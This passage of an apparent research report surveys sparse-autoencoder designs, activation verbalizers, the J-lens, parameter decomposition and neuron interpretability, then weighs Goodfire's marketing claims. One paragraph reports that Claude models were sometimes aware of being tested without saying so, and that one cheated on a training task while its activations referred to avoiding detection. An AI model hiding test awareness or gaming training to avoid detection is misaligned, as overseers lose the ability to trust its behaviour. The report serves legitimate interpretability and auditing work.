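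Firing together is not enough to make two latents parent and child in meaning. In one of the trained SAEs, a latent for times such as "weekdays" and "morning" also fired weakly on political words. A latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" therefore looked like its child. Another latent fired on 20% of all tokens, so almost any narrow latent could pass for its child. Cao and colleagues add a requirement that both directions help to reconstruct the child's concept. They train a linear probe for that concept and calculate

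$$S = \min(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p)$$

where $d^*$ is the probe's direction and $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and parent. The political latent's score with the time latent was low, because the time latent's direction had little to do with politics.

This score is a test to apply after training. During training, Tree SAE uses a sum of reconstruction errors much like the Matryoshka loss, which encourages parents to point partly towards their children's concepts. It also reassigns children that haven't fired for more than 10 million tokens. They go to parents with a large accumulated error per existing child, where extra latents are most likely to be useful.

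On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activations better. Many more of their parent–child pairs passed a strict test, in which the parent and child directions both had to be among the five most similar to the probe's direction. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they mostly covered different cases. But Tree SAEs had many dead latents, and some of the assigned pairs failed the test.

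A tree shows users where a concept sits among broader and narrower ones, so granularity is easier to see than in a list of levels. The developer still chooses the number of levels and their sizes. Each child also has only one parent. This works better for "comma", which fits under "punctuation", than for "Einstein", which could fit under "scientists", "Germany" or "famous people", so different runs could reasonably choose different parents.

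### Penalising split concepts

A developer can also keep an ordinary flat dictionary and change the penalty. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, propose cross-sample consistency regularisation, which looks at a latent's activity over a whole batch of tokens. For each latent $i$, the method finds the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and adds a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C2R}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i^2 \left(\|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_{j}\|_2\right)$$

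Here $n$ is the number of latents, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if the similarity is negative. The norm $\|Z_i\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of latent $i$'s squared activations over the batch.

Suppose, in the spelling example from the first section, that a batch contains 100 words beginning with S, five of which are "short". The first letter and the word itself each contribute a direction of length 1, and the two directions are at right angles. The "starts with S" latent can fire on all 100 words, or the "short" latent can absorb its five cases by firing at 1.41.

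| | No absorption | "Short" absorbs five cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations | 100 + 5 = 105 | 95 + 7.1 = 102.1 |
| Sum of the two norms | 10 + 2.2 = 12.2 | 9.7 + 3.2 = 12.9 |

The usual sparsity penalty depends on the sum of activations, so it favours absorption, while the sum of norms favours keeping the broad latent on. The weight $\rho_i^2$ increases the difference because it is 0 in the first case, where the directions are at right angles, and 0.5 in the second. The argument doesn't hold for every pair of latents, but Jin and colleagues prove that the sum of norms discourages absorption under a condition that 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked satisfied.

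The comparison covered four methods on Gemma 2 2B, with five training runs each. OrtSAE, one of the four, penalises similar decoder directions but doesn't consider activity over the batch in the same way. The table gives averages. "Overlap" is the average cosine similarity between a latent and its closest neighbour, and the fidelity score measures how well the model's output is preserved when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations.

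| Method | Absorption | Overlap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

The paper calls C2R best on absorption in this comparison, but the Matryoshka SAE's absorption rate was about half of C2R's. C2R had less overlap and slightly higher fidelity. Matryoshka is therefore the better choice for a developer who mainly wants broad latents without gaps, unless the small loss of fidelity matters for the intended use.

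With this approach, the developer still chooses the granularity by setting the width and the strength of the penalty, and a stronger penalty favours broader latents. Users who want separate latents for algebra and geometry may find only "mathematics", with no sign in the catalogue that the penalty could be responsible. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may suppress distinct concepts with similar directions.

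### Keeping latents that recur

None of these designs guarantees that a new random seed will give the same latents. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to build a small core that developers can reuse in new dictionaries. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE.
2. Score the latents in its smallest dictionary by how much they affect the language model's next-token predictions. A latent scores highly on a token if it is strongly active and the prediction error is sensitive to its direction.
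3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.
4. Copy their encoder directions into a new SAE, freeze them, and train everything else from scratch.

After seven cycles on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents, or 0.3% of a dictionary of 65,536, had been in the core for the last two cycles. An SAE trained with the distilled core kept using it, while a control SAE trained with 197 random directions instead gradually stopped using them. New SAEs built around the core matched or improved on ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, including absorption, but their labels scored much worse at the sparsest settings.

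Surviving these cycles is weaker evidence of a latent's stability than appearing in independent runs. Each cycle starts with the directions chosen in the last one, so survival shows only that a direction remains useful when the developer supplies it. The method freezes only the encoder directions. In the next SAE, a core latent can have a different threshold, firing rate and decoder direction, so its old label needs retesting.

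A simpler method is to train several SAEs independently and count how often each latent reappears. With $S$ runs, the recurrence of latent $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a match for } i}{S - 1}$$

Five runs take five times as much compute as one, and the result depends on what counts as a match. The developer could publish only the latents that recur in every run, but this would exclude many that usually recur. If a latent has a 75% chance of reappearing in any one run, its chance of appearing in all four others is $0.75^4 \approx 32\%$. The filter would also remove many rare latents, which an auditor may need, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fire less often. It is better to publish every latent with the number of runs it appears in and let users choose their own cutoff.

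Stability reduces the influence of the seed but not of the width. In the coloured-shapes example, every run with nine latents could find the same nine combinations, such as "blue square", and still have no latent for "blue".

### Replacing single directions with blocks

Some instability may arise because a single direction is the wrong unit. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., Goodfire, 2026) examines concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, temperature and the year. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for these concepts lie along curves or curved surfaces, which the paper calls manifolds. An SAE could represent each manifold with a small fixed group of latents that always fire together, or it could tile the manifold, using different latents for different parts.

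If an SAE tiles a continuous range of colours, nothing determines exactly where one latent should stop and the next begin. Two SAEs trained with different seeds can place the boundaries differently and reconstruct the colours equally well. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains some of the differences between seeds.

None of the five SAE designs trained on layer 19 of Llama, including Matryoshka, represented the curves compactly. Rebuilding a curve took many more latents than the number of dimensions the curve occupied, and the latents' ranges partly overlapped. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade. Someone looking for 1987 might have to combine a latent for years ending in 7 with one for the 1980s.

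A developer can try to group such latents after training. Statistics about which latents fire together separated three known families (colours, days and temperatures) well, but the similarity of decoder directions did not. Neuronpedia's lists of latents with similar directions could therefore miss members of the same family. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make the groups unreliable.

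Block-sparse featurizers build the groups into the dictionary instead. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, also from Goodfire, replace each latent with a block of $b$ directions:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in A} z_g D_g$$

Here $D_g$ contains the directions in block $g$, and $z_g$ contains $b$ numbers, which can be negative. In two of the three versions, $A$ contains the $k$ blocks with the largest norms $\|z_g\|$. The norm measures how strongly the concept is present, and the individual numbers give the input's position within that concept. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) treats an ordinary SAE as the special case of $b = 1$. With $b = 3$, one block can hold a whole helix that an ordinary SAE would divide into arcs.

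Fel and colleagues first tested the design on artificial data with known shapes. The best-matching block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance in a shape on average, compared with 53% for an SAE. In InceptionV1, an older image-recognition model, a single block responded to curves at every orientation, while each neuron or SAE latent covered only a narrow range. Someone using the SAE might have concluded that the model has many separate curve features, although one block could describe them together.

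The developer now has to choose a block size as well as a width. Reconstruction keeps improving as blocks grow, so the developer needs another criterion. Fel and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to describe the activations of DINOv3, an image model, and found that blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

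*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) independently tested blocks and SAEs on artificial data with 64 straight and 64 curved features. Both scored lower, but the gap between them was about the same. The block design had an average recovery score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.36 for an SAE with the same number of parameters. Grouping the SAE's latents after training raised its score to 0.65. When features tended to occur together, the grouped SAE's score fell to 0.59, while the block design's stayed at 0.77.

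Some features split between two blocks even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Over ten seeds, every feature fitted into a single block at least once, but many of the curved ones did so only in some runs. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem by preventing strongly overlapping blocks from firing together, which raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 0.77 to 0.90.

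Blocks can also be too large. When every block had three directions, one block sometimes held three unrelated straight features. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing block sizes, but training didn't match the sizes to the right features. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) shows a similar problem on real images, where the strongest examples for some blocks come from unrelated regions. Its method uses labelled objects to guide training, which brings in human judgement about what belongs together.

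Blocks can remove arbitrary boundaries along a curve, but they don't remove the choice of granularity. They are also currently a poor default for a language-model catalogue. Among real models, Fel and colleagues tested blocks only on image models, and they suspect that applying blocks directly to language would be a mismatch.

### What a published entry should carry

A developer about to publish a dictionary for a language model could reasonably combine the better-tested options by training a Matryoshka SAE with five seeds and an ordinary SAE of a different width. If each Matryoshka run takes 50% longer than an ordinary one, the five together take as long as 7.5 ordinary runs. A developer who can do only one run should still publish the levels and state that nobody has tested the latents against another seed.

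Users benefit from the extra runs only if the entries record what the comparisons found. The sample below extends the earlier example of a "contracts" latent that misses leases, and all its values are invented. The last column lists what existing releases already provide.

| Field | Sample value | Existing releases |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Example-7B, layer 20, residual stream, dictionary version 2.1, latent 9204 | Neuronpedia gives the model, dictionary and index |
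| Width and level | 65,536 latents, with levels ending at 2,048, 8,192 and 65,536; this latent is in level 3 | Width is on Neuronpedia |
| Sparsity and seed | L0 of 60, seed 3 | Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for one setting |
| Training text | Web text, then chats with the model's replies | On Neuronpedia |
| Label | "Contracts, except most leases" (label version 2, written by a model and checked by a person) | Neuronpedia gives the label and the model that wrote it |
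| Firing rate | 0.04% of 10 million tokens | On Neuronpedia |
| Parent | 311, "legal documents", active on 98% of this latent's tokens | No standard field |
| Children | 11417, "leases": this latent fires on 6 of its 76 test passages. 14020, "employment contracts": 49 of 50 | No standard field |
| Matches in other seeds | Found in 3 of 4, with activation correlations of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.84; no match in seed 5 | Users can compute these from Gemma Scope 2 |
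| Matches at other widths | Latent 2290 in the 16,384-latent SAE, "legal agreements", which also fires on leases | Users can compute these from open weights |
| Label precision | 48 of 50 passages on which the latent fired | Neuronpedia has overall scores for some labels |
| Label recall | Employment contracts 58 of 60, sales contracts 54 of 60, leases 8 of 80; all contracts 120 of 200 | No standard field |
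| Known gaps | Misses most leases; untested outside English and on texts over 2,000 tokens | User comments only |
| Use with | 11417; together they fire on 190 of 200 contracts | Users can make lists |

An auditor who reads this entry knows to add latent 11417, which raises recall from 60% to 95%. The two latents are at the same level, so the Matryoshka loss did nothing to prevent the gap. The missing match in seed 5 is a reason to look for a group of latents there before concluding that the run has no equivalent.

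The recall counts need to be separate for each subtype because the total depends on the test passages. Leases make up 40% of the contracts in this test. If they made up only 10%, the same latent would have a recall of about 85%:

$$0.1 \times \frac{8}{80} + 0.9 \times \frac{112}{120} = 0.85$$

The identifier and the label need separate version numbers because the developer can rewrite labels without retraining the SAE. For a concept such as the year, which the model represents along a curve, the entry should also list the other latents that cover that curve, chosen by when they fire as well as by their directions.

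A developer can fill in most of these fields automatically. Running all the dictionaries on the same text gives the firing rates, matches, and likely parents and children, although the probe test for parents takes extra work. Measuring recall takes far more work because it requires passages chosen for each concept. Using 200 passages for each of 65,536 latents would require about 13 million passages. It makes sense to begin with the latents that people use most and those that matter for safety. Recall for the others can be marked "not measured", since readers could take an empty field to mean that the developer had looked for gaps and found none.

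## Describing models without a feature catalogue

Even a complete catalogue entry describes only one latent in one dictionary, and a developer who retrains the dictionary has to repeat much of the testing. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that by 2026 researchers had given up hope of finding a single correct technique, partly because different teams' maps of the same model disagreed. Anthropic and Goodfire have since proposed several ways to describe a model without a dictionary of labelled latents. Anthropic's methods turn activations into sentences or lists of words. Goodfire splits up a model's weights, and one of its researchers argues that the model's own neurons are readable as they are.

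### Turning activations into sentences

An activation verbalizer, which describes another model's activations in sentences, is awkward to train because nobody has a set of activations with the correct descriptions attached. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, solve this with a second model. The verbalizer $V$ reads an activation $x$ and writes a description. The reconstructor $R$ reads the description and tries to produce the original activation:

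$$\hat{x} = R(V(x))$$

The researchers train the two together with reinforcement learning, rewarding descriptions that bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. The pair is an autoencoder, like an SAE, but its bottleneck is a piece of prose instead of a few active latents. The reward measures only reconstruction, yet the descriptions read as plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions suggested both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview were at times aware of being tested without saying so. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions referred to avoiding detection. On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, they indicated awareness of a test for 26% of problems, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. Part of that gap could come from comparing code with chat, so the very low rate Anthropic found in its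 own coding work is a better baseline.

The verbalizer can be rewarded for a false description if it helps the reconstructor. Suppose an activation carries a strong signal for Russia, and the verbalizer writes "a man in Moscow" when nobody has mentioned a man or Moscow. "Moscow" still raises the reward because it helps the reconstructor produce something Russian. "A man" may contribute nothing and remain because it barely lowers the reward.

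A tester could delete "a man" and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. To test "Moscow", they would have to replace it with "St Petersburg" or just "Russia". If the reconstruction is just as good, the activation gave no support for the particular city. Even a detail that passes both tests may not influence what the model does next, and testing for that influence requires an intervention.

A verbalizer can also describe the same activation at different levels of detail, such as "Moscow", "Russia" or "a foreign country". It has no fixed list of concepts, so it can in principle describe one that no SAE latent covers. But it has limited space, and training favours the words that most help its particular reconstructor. A second verbalizer, trained from another seed, could describe the same activation more broadly. Comparing two English descriptions is at least easier than matching two lists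 of latents. If a description omits a concept, that is still only weak evidence that the activation lacks it, because short descriptions can leave things out.

### Reading activations as words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. It records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the inputs are the numbers in the residual stream at some middle layer, and the outputs are the numbers at the last layer, from which the model predicts the next token. In outline, the score for a token $t$ is

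$$s_t = v_t \cdot (Jx), \qquad J = \frac{\partial x_{\text{last}}}{\partial x}$$

where $v_t$ is the vector the model uses to score that token. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J$ and treats the middle layer as if it were the last. Averaging $J$ over many passages gives one matrix per layer, so a researcher can also use it to read a direction taken from the model's weights instead of from a particular text.

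A lens of this kind can't produce a fabricated sentence, but it can miss signals because it replaces the later layers with a linear approximation. If one signal matters only when a second is present, its derivative is zero wherever the second is absent, so the lens gives it no weight there.

The lens is also biased towards information that the model is turning into words. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, alongside much more automatic processing. A list of tokens is a natural way to describe these representations, but it may reveal little about the automatic processing. Neuronpedia released a revised version of the J-lens, the J++ lens, in October.

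The tokenizer sets the level of detail. "Gold" has its own token in most vocabularies, while praseodymium, a rare element, is usually split into several. Similarly, Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries lacked latents for rare elements, because tokenizers and SAEs both use their limited entries for what occurs often. The vocabulary doesn't change with an SAE's seed, but its size is still a design choice. A concept such as "hiding evidence from a grader" also has to be pieced together from several words.

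### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the model's weights, which stay the same whatever text it reads. The method writes a weight matrix as a sum of simpler parts:

$$W = \sum_c W_c$$

Training is meant to split the original matrix into parts that add up to it, only a few of which matter on any one input. Removing a part that isn't needed for a given sentence should leave the model's output unchanged.

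The coloured shapes from the first section show why this might help. Let $b$ and $s$ be the directions for blue and square, and suppose that one part of the network responds to blue things and another responds specifically to blue squares. An SAE with latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square" would reconstruct the activation $b + s$ twice over if all three fired at full strength. It has to choose between the properties and the combination, or share the activation out between them. The weights can hold both:

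$$W = e_1 b^\top + e_2 \frac{(b + s)^\top}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The first term reads how blue the input is and writes the result to output $e_1$. The second does the same for blue squares and output $e_2$. A list of the network's operations can include both without counting anything twice.

In May 2026, Goodfire published *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, in which Bushnaq and colleagues apply parameter decomposition to language models. It follows their 2025 paper, *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*. The model's weights are fixed, but an optimisation determines how they are split. A stronger preference for few active parts could merge two operations that usually run together. Researchers therefore still have to choose a granularity, but for operations instead of concepts.

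Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, doesn't expect a single method to work best for every part of a transformer. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Balsam predicts that researchers will use parameter decomposition for attention and something like block-sparse featurizers for the residual stream. Balsam thinks the units in the MLP layers, which contain the transformer's neurons, may already be sparse and tractable.

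### The case for a model's own neurons

In many current models, a neuron has two sets of input weights, $g$ and $u$, and computes

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

SiLU stays near zero for clearly negative inputs and passes large positive ones almost unchanged, so the first factor acts as a gate. The neuron adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is its output direction. The second factor can have either sign, so when the gate is open the neuron can move the residual stream towards $w$ or away from it. These are the neuron's two poles, and they may have different roles.

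Researchers moved to SAEs largely because neurons seemed nearly impossible to interpret. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues' raters gave the median neuron in a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a second model to untangle them.

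The language-model evidence comes from a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and about 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness in what neurons respond to to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out during training from what it already detects to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think that detecting "iy" and detecting "do it yourself" were unrelated functions. Another neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on some base64 strings and some Bengali text, which contained "pr" words when decoded or translated.

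Polysemanticity is the observation that a neuron fires on seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which holds that the network packs unrelated things together because it lacks room. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation from this explanation. Cammarata accepts much of the observation but rejects superposition as the explanation.

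The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model, that fired on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who co-wrote the paper that made it famous, now describes the neuron as a detector of V shapes. It also fires on fox faces, the corners of pool tables and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

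InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural features, on the same data and at the same size, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This suggests that the old architecture caused much of the difficulty of interpreting that layer. The result is good evidence about one image model, though it bears less directly on language models.

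### From 1.7% to 90%

The two headline percentages come from different models, tools, units and standards. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison on GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. Cammarata's 2023 work interpreted 1.7% of them. With modern AI tools, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

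The sampling error on that figure is only about four percentage points either way. Since the model hasn't changed, the rise must come from better tools or a more lenient standard. Finding out how much comes from each requires scoring the old and new explanations by the same rule.

Counting poles helps too. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both are clean in

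$$0.9^2 = 81\%$$

of neurons, and even those neurons may have two jobs, one for each pole. This is a sensible way to count, because the poles push the model in opposite directions, but the older work counted neurons.

The result depends heavily on thresholds, as the essay acknowledges. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. An auditor who considers only the strongest activations will call it a Titanic neuron, while one who includes the weak ones might label it "early twentieth-century travel" or say it has three functions. Based on strong activations, about 97% of neurons in the samples that Cammarata examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures.

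Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His criticism seems right about the 90% figure, which is weak evidence until someone else applies a written definition to the same neurons. The InceptionV1 retraining and the reread examples are harder to dismiss, because they show that some supposedly arbitrary mixtures were not arbitrary.

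Nanda also doubts that readable neurons would fully explain a model. In Nanda's deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan for taking over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons (64 layers of 25,600), which form around 1.3 trillion pairs. If 2% to 4% of its poles (two per neuron) are not understood, an auditor has no reason to assume that those 65,000 to 130,000 poles are harmless.

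### Tests on other models

Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. It examines whether neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, have most of their effect when they fire strongly, whether each has only a few roles, and whether a short description predicts each neuron's behaviour.

Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the expert neurons in use raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Because the loss is averaged over text, this figure could hide damage to rare behaviour. For example, if removing weak activations raised the loss by 10 units on one token in a million, the average would rise by 0.00001.

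They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these circuits into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Modes are a better way to define a neuron's "job" than whether its top examples look alike, because they depend on how the network uses the neuron. The paper agrees that some neurons are polysemantic even by this definition. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare tornado mode that a short label would probably leave out.

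For the third question, research agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. A judge model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random ones with 95% accuracy, but random text is an easy comparison, as the "contracts" example showed. Two other results are stronger evidence. A model used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. Simulating a removed neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

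These results all concern one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the same 2.9% rise in loss as a budget and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within it. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number keeps rising:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
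|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on each token. SAEs typically describe a layer with tens or hundreds of active latents, though they may lose more information. An auditor might be unable to read all 4,600 neurons, even if each one is interpretable.

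The figure for Goodfire's model also depends on how neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which is always active, untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%, although ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, interpreted neurons by their outputs instead of by what makes them fire. They read neurons' output directions with the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing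 a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

This supports part of Cammarata's case, though the 1% measures something different from the audit's 90%. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the model recalls John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one function if judged by its output, but two unrelated functions if judged by its inputs. An auditor watching for password cracking would need to tell the two apart, and couldn't do so from the output alone.

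### Fixed neurons and variable descriptions

Leask and colleagues require canonical units to be unique, complete and atomic. Neurons meet the first condition better than SAE latents do, because everyone with the model's weights has the same neurons, whatever the seed or width of their SAE. A list of neurons is complete for the MLP layers, whose output is exactly the sum of what their neurons write. It is not complete for the whole model, because attention also writes to the residual stream. Neurons are not atomic either, since people can divide a neuron with offshoots into several narrower concepts.

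The developer sets how detailed a model's neurons are by choosing the model's size. Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. This resembles feature splitting, except that the network itself uses the finer units. An auditor can't choose a different width, but two auditors of the same model at least start from the same list of neurons.

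People can still describe the same neuron differently. "Cats and cars", "V shapes" and "pointed things" are three labels for one neuron, and each implies a different response to a pool table. Neuronpedia's November collection of neurons for nine models came with 1.3 million community explanations, so users will again have labels to search and check. A neuron can be useful even without an agreed label. Models consistently say that someone who has had four drinks should drive home if everyone else has had eight, and a Goodfire researcher traced this answer to a single neuron. The finding concerns one neuron and one behaviour, and it does not depend on the neuron's label.

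*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives the most direct comparison between neurons and a learned dictionary. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary trained to approximate an MLP layer's output from its input. Many transcoder features were single neurons, with matching directions and activations. The remaining features varied between training seeds, which supports starting with the neurons. But they also represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron did. An auditor looking for one of these concepts would have to combine several neurons or train a probe, and then decide again which cases belong to the concept.

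## Judging the claims of interpretability companies

Goodfire, whose researchers did much of the recent work on blocks, weights and neurons, also sells tools to other companies. Its funding announcements, product launches and papers make it the best-documented company selling control over a model's concepts. Buyers, journalists and regulators can use these materials to judge claims about such control, starting with how much each claim assumes about features.

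### What a claim assumes

Three common marketing phrases roughly match the three conditions for canonical units. "The model's concepts" implies that the list is unique, a "complete" map implies that it has no gaps, and "precise" control, when claimed for a product in general, implies that its entries are atomic. Nobody has shown that any published dictionary meets these conditions.

Other claims depend only on whether the tool is useful. For example, a company might claim that its monitor catches 90% of leaked addresses and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless messages. Those figures can be accurate even if another dictionary would divide the concept into different features, and a buyer can check them on its own messages.

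"Precise" can also describe a single edit. An experiment can settle a claim such as "This edit cuts swearing by 80% and lowers accuracy by less than one point", but "Our platform gives precise control" covers edits that nobody has tried yet.

### What Goodfire told investors and customers

Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024. In *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, Deng (2024) promised developers "precise controls to steer model output" and compared the controls to brain surgery.

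A month later, Goodfire's researchers described the same technology more cautiously. They reported that the company's SAE for Llama 3 had "echo" features, which are groups of latents that fire on similar text. Turning up one echo was normally enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing the behaviour frequently meant turning down more than one. A customer who turned down one "profanity" feature could therefore have left its echoes active. Many of the most influential features also had weak labels, because they often fire on punctuation or special tokens and the labelling model tended to describe the token instead of the information stored there.

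Goodfire launched Ember, its steering service, in December 2024. It named three early users: Rakuten, the AI safety group Apollo Research, and Haize Labs, which had worked with Goodfire on testing models for weaknesses. The launch post describes how early partners were using Ember but gives no results. The names are evidence that these organizations tried the product, but little evidence of how it compared with the alternatives.

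One claim in the post was specific enough to test. Ember could detect a jailbreak and respond by turning up the model's refusal feature, which Goodfire said made the model much more robust "without affecting performance, latency or cost". Goodfire tested this on jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT, a public collection, but reported no results for harmless requests in the post. A test using only jailbreaks can't show how often the detector wrongly flags harmless requests. If it flagged 2% of them, a service receiving a million harmless requests a day could refuse 20,000.

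In January 2025, Goodfire released the SAEs behind Ember. The company's researchers had tested steering towards behaviours such as "talk like a pirate", with Claude 3.5 Sonnet rating each answer from 0 to 10. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* does not report the scores or compare steering with prompting. That comparison would have been easy, since a short instruction also makes a model talk like a pirate. Sprejer and colleagues later compared Auto Steer with prompting and found a large loss of accuracy.

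The boldest wording came with the $50 million round that Menlo Ventures led in April 2025. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* describes Ember as giving "direct, programmable access" to a model's "internal thoughts". This description is accurate only if the features are the model's own units, the assumption that research on seeds and widths undermines most.

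Anthropic also invested, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable. He was describing the promise of a research field, so a journalist shouldn't quote the remark as evidence that Ember worked. Anthropic's investment was also small. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report, it was $1 million, or 2% of the round.

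In February 2026, Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* calls exact control over a model's behaviour an "ambitious goal", and gives more space to training and scientific discovery than to steering. The press release, as published by Venture Capital Access Online, says Goodfire is "betting" that people will be able to dictate a model's behaviour "without off-target effects", which is a hope rather than a result.

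The announcement also reports that Goodfire had used interpretability in training to cut one language model's hallucinations by half. It doesn't name the model or say what the company counted. Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements, 200 of them false, and after training makes 500, 100 of them false. Its false statements have halved, but its error rate is still 20%. A buyer therefore also needs the number of correct statements before and after training. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's research post about this work, says the training had no off-target effects. That finding comes from one experiment and can cover only the effects the researchers measured.

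### The end of the Ember demo and the start of Silico

Goodfire closed its SAE demo and API the same month. The notice on its 2024 post gives no reason. The company was already moving towards training and towards working closely with selected partners, so it may have closed them because its business was changing rather than because the features were faulty.

Goodfire's Dan Balsam has since discussed Ember's limits without linking them to the closure. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam said users had to hunt for a "sweet spot" because too little steering did nothing and too much produced gibberish, and blamed this on steering in a straight line. Balsam also called steering "cheating as a solution". In Balsam's view, steering is good evidence that a mechanism matters, but the goal is a model that gets the behaviour right without outside correction. Buyers in 2024 would have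 found this useful, since the early marketing presented steering as the product.

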